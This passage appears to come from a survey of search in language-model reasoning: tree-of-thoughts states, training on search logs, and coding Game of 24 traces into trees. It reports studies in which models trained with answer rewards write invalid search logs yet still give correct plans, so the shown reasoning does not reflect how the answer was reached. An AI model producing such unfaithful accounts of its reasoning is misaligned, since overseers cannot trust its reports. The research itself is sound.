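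The distance to the goal has a similar problem. Classical algorithms such as A* rank a state by adding its cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, A* is guaranteed to find a lowest-cost solution. A language model usually rates how likely a partial solution is to succeed instead, and a state can be almost certain to succeed while still being twenty steps from the end. Programs can convert the rating into something that behaves like a cost, for example by taking its negative logarithm, but the result still isn't a count of steps. None of the systems in Sharon's survey calculates its estimate from an explicit model of the task. Those that run A* on reasoning steps therefore have no guarantee of finding a lowest-cost solution.

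The length of a thought is a convention too. The designer of a Blocksworld system can let a thought be one move or several, so the same plan can be five thoughts deep in one tree and two in another. In one of the systems Sharon surveys, a single thought can be anything from one step to the whole rest of the solution. Sharon therefore distinguishes the problem graph, which connects arrangements of blocks by moves, from the tree of thoughts, which connects texts. The depth of a solution is a property of the problem graph, whereas the number of thoughts on a path depends on how someone divided the text. An analyst who divides a finished trace into steps makes the same sort of choice, but has no program code that defines the steps.

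### Two meanings of "state"

Sharon defines a state as a text, but people who discuss search in a puzzle usually use "state" to mean the situation that the text describes. The two definitions are not equivalent, even in the blocks example.

| Text so far | Situation it describes |
|---|---|
| The problem | A on B, B on C, C on the table |
| The problem, "Put A on the table" | A on the table, B on C, C on the table |
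| The problem, "Put A on the table", "Put A back on B" | A on B, B on C, C on the table |

The last row has a longer text than the first but the same arrangement of blocks. The model has therefore reached a third state if a state is the text so far, but is back at the start if a state is the situation the text describes.

If the state is the text so far, a single growing text can never return to an earlier state, because every new sentence makes a new text. An outside program can return to one by sending the model the old text without the additions. Any claim that a model backtracks within one trace must therefore be about the situation the text describes, and someone has to work out what that situation is.

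Sharon argues that a sequence of thoughts implicitly determines a unique situation, the one that results from carrying out its steps in order. This is true of legal moves in Blocksworld. It is less clearly true of the illegal proposal to move A from under B, which describes no possible arrangement, and a page of mathematical argument may contain no moves at all. The situation also leaves out what the solver has learned. Someone who moves A, sees that this doesn't help and moves it back has restored the blocks but is in a new knowledge state in Newell and Simon's sense.

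Separate branches of a tree can also describe the same situation in different text. Sharon's third option above leaves all three blocks on the table, and so does the shorter plan of putting A and then B there directly. *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (2025) gives an example from arithmetic word problems. The question in one branch is how many pages Julie read yesterday, and in another it is the number of pages Julie finished reading yesterday. A program that compares only the wording will explore both.

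Such repetition is common. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) compared a model's continuations during tree search on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Most had a similarity score above 0.95, where 1 means practically the same. More similar continuations tended to give fewer distinct final answers. A tree with 50 nodes may therefore contain far fewer than 50 different ideas, and counting the "approaches" in a trace may overstate their variety in the same way.

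Programs can merge nodes that seem equivalent. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) turns each new step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups steps whose numbers are close. In Blocksworld, a program could instead compare the arrangements of blocks exactly. Similarity of meaning is a weaker test, since two lines of algebra that differ in one digit can look nearly identical but lead to different answers. Sharon lists reliable detection of duplicates as an open problem.

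### Sampling and repair

Researchers often also describe two simpler methods as search. In the first, the model writes many complete solutions independently, and a separate step chooses among them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes two common ways to choose. Best-of-N scores every solution and takes the one with the highest score. Self-consistency takes the most frequent final answer, on the assumption that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer while mistakes lead to many different ones.

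Both are generate-and-test methods, like the thief trying combinations, because neither continues from a partial solution and a failed attempt has no effect on the next. Xiao and Zhu use "search scaling" for the whole practice of spending more computation on an answer. The term covers these methods as well as tree search, so readers can't tell from it which of the classical parts a system has.

Yao and colleagues compared two ways of choosing an answer in the Game of 24, each with 100 step-by-step solutions per puzzle. Taking the most common answer solved 9% of the puzzles. Counting a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 solutions was right, which is equivalent to having a perfect goal test, gave 49%. Both used the same kind of candidate solutions, so most of the difference came from how the answer was chosen.

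If every puzzle had given the model the same 4% chance on each attempt, 100 independent attempts would have solved about 98% of them (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰), rather than 49%. The model must have had almost no chance of solving many of the puzzles, however often it tried. Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of the step-by-step attempts had already failed after the first operation, because the remaining numbers could no longer make 24. Tree search can reject such an opening without exploring it further, but it cost more overall, at about $0.74 per puzzle against $0.47 for the 100 samples.

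The second method, iterative repair, starts from a complete draft and revises it. A state is now a whole solution, such as a finished program or essay, and the operator produces a new version in response to criticism. Sharon classes this as local search and compares it to hill climbing. The comparison is slightly inexact, because hill climbing moves only to a state that scores better, while a simple repair loop accepts the model's next version even if it is worse.

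Repair lets the critic check the whole solution, including how its parts fit together. But if the draft rests on a bad idea, small revisions may never replace that idea, and the loop keeps no list of alternatives to return to. On the Game of 24, up to ten rounds of revision solved 27% of the puzzles, even though the model was told after each round whether its answer was correct.

In reasoning traces, models often appear to repair their work. A model may finish a solution, find an error in the fourth line, and rewrite from there. This is backtracking only if the model continues from the third line in a different way.

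### Without the outside program

A model that writes a single trace has no separate program to store the open nodes and choose among them. Suppose it notes that it could also start with 10 − 4, then tries 13 − 9 first. The unused option stays in the text, but no code lists it, scores it or makes the model return to it. The model has to find it again while also doing the arithmetic. Researchers can train models to write out this bookkeeping, and they can try to reconstruct a tree from a trace that doesn't contain one explicitly.

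When the outside program abandons a branch, it usually leaves that branch out of the next request, so the model can't be misled by the failure or learn from it, and may make the same mistake on another branch. In a single trace, by contrast, a failed attempt remains part of the input for everything that follows.

The largest difference is in the effect of evaluations. In the crossword system, the program drops any position that GPT-4 rates "impossible," but a model that writes "this looks impossible" in its own trace can still continue that line of reasoning.

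## Models trained on written records of search

Researchers can also train a model to keep track of a search in its own text. They run an ordinary search program on many puzzles, record each step, and train the model on these logs. Given a new puzzle, the model writes a log and then an answer, without an outside program to store the search tree. Because the training logs come from a known algorithm and use a fixed notation, each line has a defined meaning, and a program can check whether the model's log describes a possible search.

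### Writing a tree as a line of text

A search tree branches, but a model writes one word after another. The usual solution is to record the steps in the order in which the search program took them. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, give an example in which a walker on a grid has to get from row 7, column 6 to row 5, column 2. In slightly plainer words, the log runs:

```
state 0 is (7,6)
up from 0      gives state 1, (6,6)
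up from 1      gives state 2, (5,6)
left           blocked, wall at (5,5)
left from 1    gives state 3, (6,5)
up             blocked, wall at (5,5)
left from 3    gives state 4, (6,4)
up from 4      gives state 5, (5,4)
right          blocked, wall at (5,5)
left from 5    gives state 6, (5,3)
left from 6    gives state 7, (5,2), the goal
plan: up, left, left, up, left, left
```

State 3 follows state 2 in the text but branches off from state 1 in the tree. The search moved up from state 1 to state 2, found a wall on the left, then backtracked to state 1 and went left from there. The plan leaves out state 2 because it isn't on the route.

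The program chose its steps by their distance from the goal, but the log contains no evaluations, which made the lines about walls important. When Kang and colleagues left those lines out, their models failed to learn a valid search. The researchers suggest that the program then seemed to skip its preferred move for no reason, which made its rule harder to learn.

### Training on logs instead of solutions

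In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained two language models of the same size on Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target number varies. One model learned from logs of search on 500,000 puzzles, produced by 12 programs they wrote based on breadth-first and depth-first search. Only about 57% of these logs reach a solution. The other model learned from correct solutions to all 500,000 puzzles, with no failed attempts. On new puzzles, the model trained on logs solved 51.27% and the model trained on solutions solved 25.73%.

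The programs did slightly better on average than the model that learned from them, but the model also had to do the arithmetic, and made about two errors per log. The states it visited overlapped most with those of one depth-first program, but the overlap score was 0.57, where 1 would mean the same states, so the model did not copy any single program.

Gandhi and colleagues wrote states, moves, returns and goal tests into the logs, but left out the evaluations so that the model could develop its own. One log starts from 74, 24, 36 and 44, with 18 as the target. It lists five possible first steps, then follows up the first, fifth, second, third and fourth, in that order. The numbers left after these steps add up to 90, 106, 106, 130 and 130 respectively, so the program was starting with the steps that left a sum closest to 18. The log doesn't include these sums, so a model trained on it has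 to learn the rule from the order of the steps, and an analyst has to recover the evaluation the same way.

After further training that favored correct logs, the models also solved about 4% of a set of puzzles that none of the 12 programs had solved. Gandhi and colleagues see this as a possible sign of new search strategies. This is weak evidence, because a model that departed from the programs at random would also sometimes find a solution they missed.

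In "Beyond A*", Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained models on logs of A*, an algorithm that ranks states by their distance from the start plus their estimated distance to the goal. These logs contain evaluations. For example, the line "close 0 1 c1 c2" means that A* has chosen to continue from cell (0,1), which is one step from the start and an estimated two steps from the goal. On more than 90% of test mazes, the models reproduced logs thousands of tokens long without error. They also needed far fewer training examples than models trained only on finished plans.

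The difference was smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the goal unreachable. With 64 attempts per puzzle, a model trained on logs found a shortest plan for 90.8% of the puzzles, compared with 86.8% for a plan-only model of the same size. A plan-only model about 17 times larger reached 92.2%.

Lehnert and colleagues then had the log-trained model write 32 logs for each training puzzle, and trained it again on the shortest log that ended in an optimal plan. After three rounds, the model, called Searchformer, found optimal plans for 93.7% of the test puzzles, with logs 26.8% shorter on average than those of A*. They conclude that it had discovered a more efficient way of searching. But they selected logs by length and final plan, without checking the steps in between, so the model may also have learned to leave steps out.

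In both studies, the models trained on logs wrote far more text than the models they were compared with, so the extra computation could explain some of the improvement. It can't be the whole explanation in Countdown, because the solution is a branch of the log, and a log about another puzzle wouldn't contain it. Searchformer writes its plan separately after the log, so it could in principle have computed the plan without relying on the log.

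### Backtracking in text that can only grow

A model writing a single log can't remove a failed branch from its input the way an outside program can, so it can only backtrack by writing more. Experimenters can delete the failed branch to test whether it mattered, as they have done with the game four-in-a-row.

To continue from an earlier state, the model has to recover it from text that may be hundreds of lines back, and ordinary reasoning models can get this wrong. The text may not even indicate which state it is returning to. Without the state numbers, the log above would begin like this:

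```
start at (7,6)
up      gives (6,6)
up      gives (5,6)
left    blocked, wall at (5,5)
left    gives (6,5)
```

The last line must start from (6,6), but only its result, (6,5), shows this. Continuing from (5,6) would lead into the wall. A reader can work out the starting point on a grid because every move can be reversed. When a model writes "let me try a different approach" in the middle of a proof, the reader may have nothing comparable to work from.

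Log designers have several ways to avoid this. Stream of Search records a return with a line such as "Moving to Node #0,4", whose label gives the whole route from the starting state. The depth-first maze logs in *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) list every cell again on the way back, so a return from column 4 to column 1 includes columns 3 and 2. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) lists all the unvisited states at every step, which keeps the available choices visible but makes the log much longer.

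Kang and colleagues use a method that needs less text, the parent pointer, which adds a short reference to each step, such as the "from 1" in the first log. *Conversational Semantic Parsing for Dialog State Tracking* (2020) used the idea earlier. It had a model pick the parent of each new node in a tree, so that the model no longer had to write long strings of closing brackets.

A model can also recover from a mistake without backtracking. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) trains models to write a special token after a move that crosses a wall. An outside program then discards the whole attempt and runs the model again. In mazes, this raised the share of valid routes by 9.3 percentage points, with an average of 1.7 attempts per maze. This method is generate-and-test, since each new attempt starts from the beginning.

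### Does seeing the whole history help?

A model that still sees its failed branches could use them to choose better on later ones. Kang and colleagues tested whether it does, using the grid task above, Blocksworld with four to ten blocks, and Sokoban with two boxes. They compared three arrangements:

- A judge sees only the current state, a possible move and the goal. An outside program keeps the tree, has the judge score every open move, and makes the one with the best score.
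- A model writes the whole search as a log without parent pointers.
- A model writes the same kind of log with parent pointers.

All three used the same small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. For each task, it first learned from 20,000 puzzles solved by a search program with a hand-written heuristic. It then practiced on 20,000 more by reinforcement learning, which makes the attempts that earn more reward more likely. An attempt with an invalid log or a wrong plan earned nothing. A correct one with n search steps earned

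R = 1 − 0.005 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹)

The deduction grows with every step but never reaches 0.5, so a long correct search always earned more than a failure. The results after this training were:

| | Blocksworld | Grid | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, current state only | 99.8% solved, 8.56 steps | 100%, 16.99 steps | 99.1%, 64.08 steps |
| Whole log, no parents | 97.3%, 8.25 steps | 94.9%, 14.80 steps | 85.9%, 63.54 steps |
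| Whole log, with parents | 100%, 7.31 steps | 100%, 14.28 steps | 89.6%, 52.82 steps |

Without parent pointers, the model with the whole history solved fewer puzzles than the judge in all three tasks and took only slightly fewer steps in two of them. With parent pointers, it took fewer steps than the judge in all three tasks and solved every Blocksworld and grid puzzle.

In Sokoban, the model still solved far fewer puzzles than the judge. The comparison is uneven because an outside program works out the result of every move for the judge, while the model has to write the new positions of the worker and boxes itself. When Kang and colleagues prevented the model from writing illegal moves, it solved 98.9% of puzzles in 54.70 steps. They could do this only for logs with parent pointers, since a program can't check whether a move is legal without the state it starts from.

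Parent pointers seem to have helped the model more with reading a route off the log than with finding one. Without them, the log already contained a route to the goal in 94% of failures on the grid and 71% of those in Sokoban, but the model wrote down a wrong plan. With them, the Sokoban figure fell to 45%. Combined with the overall failure rates, these figures imply that the search itself missed the goal in about 4% of Sokoban puzzles without parent pointers and about 6% with them.

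That calculation is rough, partly because Kang and colleagues gave credit to logs without parents for any route that could be pieced together from the visited states. But it suggests that the higher solve rate is mostly not evidence of better search. The lower number of steps is better evidence, since writing a wrong plan at the end doesn't save a model any steps. Kang and colleagues also found that the model with parent pointers spread its visits more widely over the grid, as it might if it were avoiding explored areas, but the difference was small (an average distance of 4.19 between visited cells, against 3.99 for the judge).

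### Right answers after invalid logs

A log can be correctly formatted and still describe an impossible search. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) introduces a checker that replays an A* log line by line and keeps its own lists of open and finished cells. It rejects the log at the first impossible step, such as entering a wall or continuing from a cell that was never on the open list. It also rejects the log if the model's final plan differs from the route in the log.

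One study trained models from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, each with a log of its A* search and a correct plan. A model trained on mazes without loops solved 79.9% of new mazes of that kind, and 97.7% of its correct plans came after a valid log. For a model trained and tested on mazes like Searchformer's, 81.1% of correct plans came after a valid log. In a separate test, a model with less training data was given mazes that required longer searches than any in its training set. It solved 16.2% of the hardest group, and only about half of those correct plans came after a valid log.

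Valmeekam and colleagues then trained new models on swapped logs, pairing each maze and its correct plan with the log of a search through some other maze. On mazes without loops, the model trained on swapped logs solved 83.3%, slightly more than the model trained on correct logs, while a model trained on plans alone solved 10.0%. On Searchformer's kind of maze, the swapped-log model solved 89.1% and the correct-log model 56.2%. None of the logs that the swapped-log models wrote were valid. These logs typically began from the wrong cell or ran into walls, but were followed by a correct plan.

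Someone reading such a log without the maze would find states, operators, evaluations, selection and perhaps backtracking. But the log describes a search through a different maze, so the model must have found the route by internal computation. This is plausible because two 2024 studies, reported in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), found that models trained on mazes represent internally which cells connect. Writing an irrelevant log may help by giving the model more computation before it commits to a plan. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the log works like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whatever it means to a human reader.

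The experiment shows that a model can write a well-formed log and produce a correct plan without using what the log describes. It doesn't show that models trained on correct logs ignore them, and some of its data suggest that the log and the plan are closely connected. The figures imply that, across five kinds of test maze, the model trained on correct logs of loop-free mazes gave a correct plan after nearly all of its valid logs but only about 3% of its invalid ones. Part of this difference follows from the checker's definition of a valid log, and a hard maze might cause errors in both the log and the plan, but a valid log from this model was still a reliable sign of a correct plan.

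Correct logs also did better than swapped logs when Valmeekam and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a larger model that had already learned from ordinary text, on A* logs written in English. The advantage held on all five kinds of maze. On mazes with many long corridors, the model solved 99.3% after training with correct logs, 76.6% with swapped logs and 78.2% with plans alone, so swapped logs gave no benefit there. The researchers still consider these results largely consistent with their main finding, because training on swapped logs greatly improved on the model before this training, but training on plans alone did too.

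Kang and colleagues' two log formats recorded the same searches and differed only in the parent pointers, so their results are also hard to explain if only the general form of a log matters. Training a model on logs with randomly assigned parents would be a useful further test. If it did as well as the model trained on correct parents, the benefit would have to come from something other than the tree the pointers describe.

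Rewarding correct answers can weaken the connection between a model's log and its plan. Valmeekam and colleagues used such a reward to further train the model that had learned from Searchformer's kind of maze. Its solve rate rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct plans that came after a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on loop-free mazes improved without such a fall. Kang and colleagues guarded against the problem by giving no reward for a correct plan after an invalid log, but this requires a program that can check every line.

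## The Game of 24: finding states and moves in a free-form trace

Ordinary reasoning models don't write in a fixed notation that a program can replay, but the rules of some puzzles determine what counts as a state or a move. In the Game of 24, the state is the collection of numbers left, and a move replaces two of them with the result of one arithmetic step. For example, 3, 11, 11 and 12 make 24 as (3 − 11/11) × 12. The first move divides 11 by 11, which leaves 1, 3 and 12.

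These four numbers allow 22 different first steps, and a program can list them all. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) defines the goal as the state in which 24 is the only number left, and reports that the tree for a puzzle contains 3,698 states on average.

An analyst can also treat the expression built so far as the state, as *TSLM* (2026) does. After 11/11 = 1, both 3 × 1 and 3 / 1 leave the numbers 3 and 12, so they lead to the same state if the state is the remaining numbers, but to two different states if it is the expression.

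An outside program that runs the search can make the model print the state. The prompt in *Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search* (2026) requires each step to have the form "A op B = C (remaining: X Y Z)". A model that writes freely often leaves out the remaining numbers, so the reader has to work them out.

### Coding a trace line by line

The trace below is made up, but its three attempts come from a diagram in *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) that shows how the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved this puzzle.

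| Line of the trace | Coding | Numbers left |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "11 + 11 is 22." | 11 + 11 = 22 | 3, 12, 22 |
| 2. "Minus 3 is 19." | 22 − 3 = 19 | 12, 19 |
| 3. "Plus 12 is 31, too high." | 19 + 12 = 31, goal test fails | 31 |
| 4. "What about 12 / 3 = 4? Then 22 + 4 = 26." | Return to 3, 12, 22, then two steps, goal test fails | 4, 22, then 26 |
| 5. "I could make 24 as 2 × 12." | No arithmetic step | Unclear |
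| 6. "11 / 11 is 1, and 3 − 1 is 2." | Return to the start, then two steps | 1, 3, 12, then 2, 12 |
| 7. "2 × 12 = 24." | 2 × 12 = 24, goal test passes | 24 |
| 8. "That uses 3, 12 and both 11s once each." | Check, no new state | 24 |

Line 4 contains unmarked backtracking. The reader can infer it because the line's two steps use 3, 12 and 22, and the only earlier state with all three is the one after line 1. If the line had stopped at "12 / 3 = 4", the reader couldn't tell whether the model had returned to that state or started again from the original numbers.

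Line 5 doesn't fit the coding because it doesn't combine any of the available numbers. It sets a subgoal of making 2 from 3, 11 and 11. This is means-ends analysis, and it explains why the model tries 11/11 next. If the coder records only the remaining numbers, line 6 looks like a lucky guess.

### What the coder has to supply

Real traces require more interpretation. Zeng and colleagues print DeepSeek-R1's trace for another puzzle (2, 8, 10, 10). Early on, the model divides 10 by 10 to get 1, and writes that 8*2*1 would be 16. This expression takes two steps but doesn't show their order. The model could have gone through the state 1, 16 or the state 2, 8, so the coder has to pick one.

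Later, the model writes 10/(10/(8-2)), correctly works it out as 6, and continues "Then 6* something". The expression has already used all four numbers, so the attempt is over under the rules, but the model apparently treats another number as still available. Coding the official state would hide this mistake.

The solution, 8 * (2 + (10/10)), begins with the same division of 10 by 10 that the model had tried near the start. The model may have returned to that earlier state, or it may have come up with the division again without using the earlier attempt. The text would look the same in both cases, but a coder who merges identical states will record a return.

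Some steps are missing altogether. On the same puzzle, another reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, writes more than 50 lines, mostly about how to format its answer. It then states the solution, (10+2)*(10-8)=24, and gives the arithmetic steps as a check. Nothing in the text shows that the model found the solution through these steps, but a coder who placed them before the solution would make the trace look like a search that went straight to the goal.

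Models also mention candidates without working them out. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) quote a trace for 2, 2, 3, 3 in which the model suggests "3*8, 4*6, 12+12, etc." in a single sentence. This counts as generation, but none of the three is a legal first step, because the puzzle has no 4, 6, 8 or 12. In their system, a language model labels what each sentence does, and an ordinary program then attaches the sentence to a tree that includes subgoals. The program gives each suggestion its own branch. When the model later asks whether it can make 8 and multiply by 3, the program connects that question to the existing 3*8 branch.

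The program also needs rules about where a step starts. In one trace, the model was trying to make 44/3 from 4 and 9, then wrote that it would try another approach, followed by "9*4=36". The numbers fit the old subgoal, but the program treats the line as a fresh start because of the announced change. This rule is sensible, but a different one would produce a different tree from the same words.

### ReJump's tree and visits

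Zeng and colleagues developed ReJump as a standard format for coded traces. It consists of a tree of partial solutions, called nodes, and a list of the model's visits to them in order. Each transition from one visit to the next has one of three labels: calculate, verify or backtrack. In this format, the trace for 3, 11, 11, 12 becomes:

```
start        3, 11, 11, 12
calculate    11+11, 3, 12
calculate    (11+11)−3, 12
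calculate    (11+11)−3+12 = 31
backtrack    11+11, 3, 12
calculate    11+11, 12/3
calculate    (11+11)+12/3 = 26
backtrack    3, 11, 11, 12
calculate    11/11, 3, 12
calculate    3−11/11, 12
calculate    (3−11/11)×12 = 24
verify       3, 11, 11, 12
verify       (3−11/11)×12 = 24
```

The labels mix moves in the puzzle with steps that control the search. Calculating applies an operator, since it combines two numbers. Backtracking and verifying do not change the numbers. In VanLehn's general procedure, backtracking would be a choice from the list of active states, and the check in line 8 would be part of the goal test.

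This affects any count of steps. The list has twelve transitions, but the trace contains eight arithmetic steps. Neither of the two backtracking transitions corresponds to a sentence in the trace, because the coding instructions require a backtracking transition whenever the model abandons one attempt and starts another. The check in line 8 counts twice, because the instructions represent a general check as one transition from the answer to the original numbers and another back to the answer.

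Li and colleagues keep moves and control further apart. Their labels cover deriving, verifying and rejecting a result, but not backtracking. Their program instead detects a change of branch by comparing where successive steps attach to the tree.

ReJump does not record subgoals or judgments about how promising a state is. It therefore drops line 5 from the list, and it would also drop DeepSeek-R1's remark in the other puzzle that 10 − 10 = 0 "might not be helpful". A ReJump tree can show states, operators and returns, but an analyst has to go back to the text to find out whether the model evaluated its options and acted on the result.

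### Six measures

Zeng and colleagues calculate six measures from the tree and the visits. In the table, an attempt is a series of calculations that ends at a leaf, the last node on a branch.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Solution count | Number of leaves, including unfinished attempts | 3 |
| Jump distance | Average number of links in the tree between the ends of successive attempts | (4 + 6) / 2 = 5 |
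| Success rate | Share of attempts that reach a correct answer | 1/3 |
| Verification rate | Share of transitions with the label "verify" | 2/12 |
| Overthinking rate | Share of attempts that come after the first correct one | 0/3 |
| Forgetting rate | Share of traces in which the model calculates its way to the same leaf again | This trace doesn't count |

The jump distance from 31 to 26 is 4 because both attempts start with 11 + 11. The distance from 26 to 24 is 6 because these attempts share only the original numbers.

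If the model had continued after line 8 and calculated 11 + 11 − 3 + 12 = 31 again, the tree would still have three leaves, but the trace would contain four attempts. The success rate would fall to 1/4, the overthinking rate would rise to 1/4, and the trace would count toward the forgetting rate. Calling this "forgetting" is an interpretation, since the model could repeat a calculation to check it.

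A complete attempt at this game always takes three steps, so the jump distance can't exceed 6. A model would reach this maximum by going back to the original numbers after every failure and starting with a different first step. It would never reuse a partial result, so a model can get the highest possible exploration score through plain generate-and-test.

The success rate depends partly on when a model stops, so it doesn't isolate how good each attempt was. A model that stops at its first correct answer scores 1 if it succeeds on the first attempt and 1/10 if it succeeds on the tenth.

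### How accurately a second model draws the tree

Zeng and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to code the traces. It first wrote out the tree for a trace, then used this tree in a second request to list the visits. The researchers tested the results in two ways.

For the Game of 24, the test started from 82 trees, constructed and checked by hand, with 4 to 20 nodes each. Gemini wrote a reasoning text to match each tree, and people corrected the texts. Gemini then had to recover the trees and visits from the texts. The average similarity to the originals was .943 for the trees and .940 for the visits, where 1 is a perfect match.

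Tree similarity depends on how many nodes someone would have to insert or delete to turn one tree into the other:

similarity = 1 − (insertions + deletions) / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

In a tree of 20 nodes, .943 corresponds to about one extra or missing node. Visit similarity compares how often one label follows another, such as how often "verify" comes after "calculate".

The second test used real traces by DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. People judged whether each extraction was correct. A single extraction passed for 81% of DeepSeek-R1's traces and 80% of QwQ-32B's. At least one of three extractions passed for 90% and 94%, respectively, but someone has to identify the correct one to use it.

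The .943 score gives partial credit, so it doesn't mean that 94% of the trees were correct. A 20-node tree with one missing node scores .95, though a person judging the whole extraction might reject it. The similarity measures also ignore what the nodes contain, so a tree of the right shape would score 1 even if every expression in it were wrong.

The artificial texts probably also made the first test easier. Gemini wrote them from finished trees, so they may have contained few of the abandoned fragments and unannounced returns that complicate real traces. Many of the findings about models depend on accuracy on real Game of 24 traces, which neither test measures.

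On this game, traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-14B, a model without reasoning training, had a tree similarity of only .360 but a visit similarity of .873. Compared with these figures, Gemini's tree score of .943 is strong evidence that it recovered the shape of the trees, but its visit score of .940 is less impressive. The choice of coder also matters, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored .867 for trees and .672 for visits on the same texts.

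Li and colleagues tested their system on 40 real Game of 24 traces from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. Their labeling model gave about 95% of the steps a suitable label, under a standard that ignored distinctions the tree-building program didn't need. When a step had content to identify, such as the calculation it referred to, the model got that content exactly right only about 85% of the time. They had developed the system on the same traces, so it may do worse on new ones. An error in one state can also carry over to later steps that build on it.

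Human speech presents similar difficulties. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people thinking aloud while they played the Game of 24, then used software to transcribe the recordings and code them as search graphs. The automatic coding agreed only moderately with human coders, even though the puzzle's rules define the states and moves.

### What the trees show about models

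Zeng and colleagues used ReJump to compare five reasoning models from 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini Beta reached similar accuracy, but DeepSeek-R1 tried more solutions and made longer jumps, while Grok tried fewer and succeeded in a larger share of its attempts. On the puzzle 3, 11, 11, 12, Grok went straight to the solution and checked it, whereas DeepSeek-R1 found the same solution after several failures.

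Claude 3.7 Sonnet explored little and was among the least accurate, but it had a limit of 1,048 tokens. With a limit of 10,000, it could solve every Game of 24 puzzle in the test. Its small trees may therefore be due more to the limit than to how the model reasons.

The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B solved more puzzles than the ordinary models they came from, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, which were instructed to reason step by step. Success rates within a trace were similar, but the reasoning models made more attempts and varied them more. Their traces also contained more verification, overthinking and forgetting. Their advantage on this game seems to come largely from trying more candidates. But the similar success rates don't show that each attempt was equally good, because a longer search that stops at the first solution tends to have a lower rate.

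Zeng and colleagues gave two ordinary models up to three of DeepSeek-R1's traces as examples. With more examples, the models' patterns of calculating, verifying and backtracking generally became more like DeepSeek-R1's, but the structure of their search trees and their accuracy did not change consistently. A higher rate of backtracking alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at search.

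During reinforcement learning on the Game of 24, Qwen3-1.7B's success rate and jump distance both rose. Qwen3-8B's success rate also rose during training on mathematics problems, but its jumps became shorter. Zeng and colleagues conclude that training adapts a model's reasoning to the task. This fits the results, though the two models also differed in size.

Reasoning models often keep going after they find a solution. Li and colleagues found that 57% of the tokens in Qwen3-8B's correct traces on this game came after the first correct solution. Their prompt required a check before the answer, which accounts for some of this. But 31% of the failed traces also contained a correct solution. More than half of these ended with a wrong answer, and about a third ran out of tokens. A classical search program would have returned the solution as soon as it passed the goal test.

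Zeng and colleagues also tested whether their measures could improve accuracy. They had QwQ-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus write three traces per puzzle, and chose the one with the largest jump distance. Accuracy was 82% for QwQ-32B and 84% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, compared with 76% and 77% for a majority vote among the three answers. Separately, they wrote four prompts that encouraged bolder exploration and used the one that produced the largest jump distance. Accuracy rose from 73% to 78% for QwQ-32B and from 76% to 82% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

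The gains suggest that jump distance carries some information about which traces succeed on this game. Choosing answers by jump distance isn't useful here, though, because a program can run the goal test on every answer. The tree also wasn't always necessary for these gains. When Zeng and colleagues asked Gemini to rate how exploratory each trace was, choosing by its ratings gave the same 82% for QwQ-32B but no improvement for Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

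The best jump distance also depends on the task. When Zeng and colleagues instead chose the trace with the smallest jump distance, accuracy rose from 91% to 96% on a simplified Sudoku and from 31% to 38% on a set of logic-grid puzzles.

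## Puzzles with checkable states: is the exploration systematic?

ReJump's trees record what a model tried without setting a standard for what it should have tried. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) propose such a standard in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*. They argue that reasoning models wander among possible solutions instead of exploring them systematically, and that this does not show on easy problems.

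### A definition and its gaps

Lu and colleagues define a problem by four things: the set S of all states, the initial state s₀, the set G of goal states, and a function T. T(s′, s) is 1 if a solver can go directly from s′ to s, and 0 otherwise. An exploration is a sequence of states that begins with s₀. It is systematic if it meets three conditions:

- **Validity:** T allows every transition in the sequence.
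- **Effectiveness:** the sequence contains at least one goal state.
- **Necessity:** every state is needed. A state is not needed if someone could cut it, alone or together with others, and still have a valid sequence with as many goals and dead ends. A dead end is a non-goal state that leads directly only to states the solver has already visited.

These conditions exclude some thorough searches. Suppose a solver must measure 5 liters with a 4-liter jug and a 6-liter jug. Filling, emptying and pouring always leave an even number of liters in each jug, so the puzzle has no solution. A solver who visits every reachable state proves this, but fails the effectiveness condition.

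Backtracking can violate validity. In the Game of 24, no legal move undoes an addition, so a trace that goes from 31 back to 3, 12 and 22 makes an invalid transition if T contains only the moves of the puzzle. Adding steps back to the previous state would not be enough, because a model that writes "let's start over" jumps straight to a much earlier state. The definition fits such traces only if T allows a return to any state the solver has visited.

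The necessity condition excludes much of heuristic search. Suppose a solver takes one step, decides that it looks unpromising, goes back and reaches the goal another way. The abandoned state still had unexplored successors, so it was not a dead end, and it could be cut without losing anything. A* often abandons states like this. But a solver who guesses the whole solution correctly at the first attempt meets all three conditions after seeing almost none of the space. The definition therefore doesn't measure coverage, which is what Lu and colleagues mostly discuss and later test.

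### Why wandering might not show on easy problems

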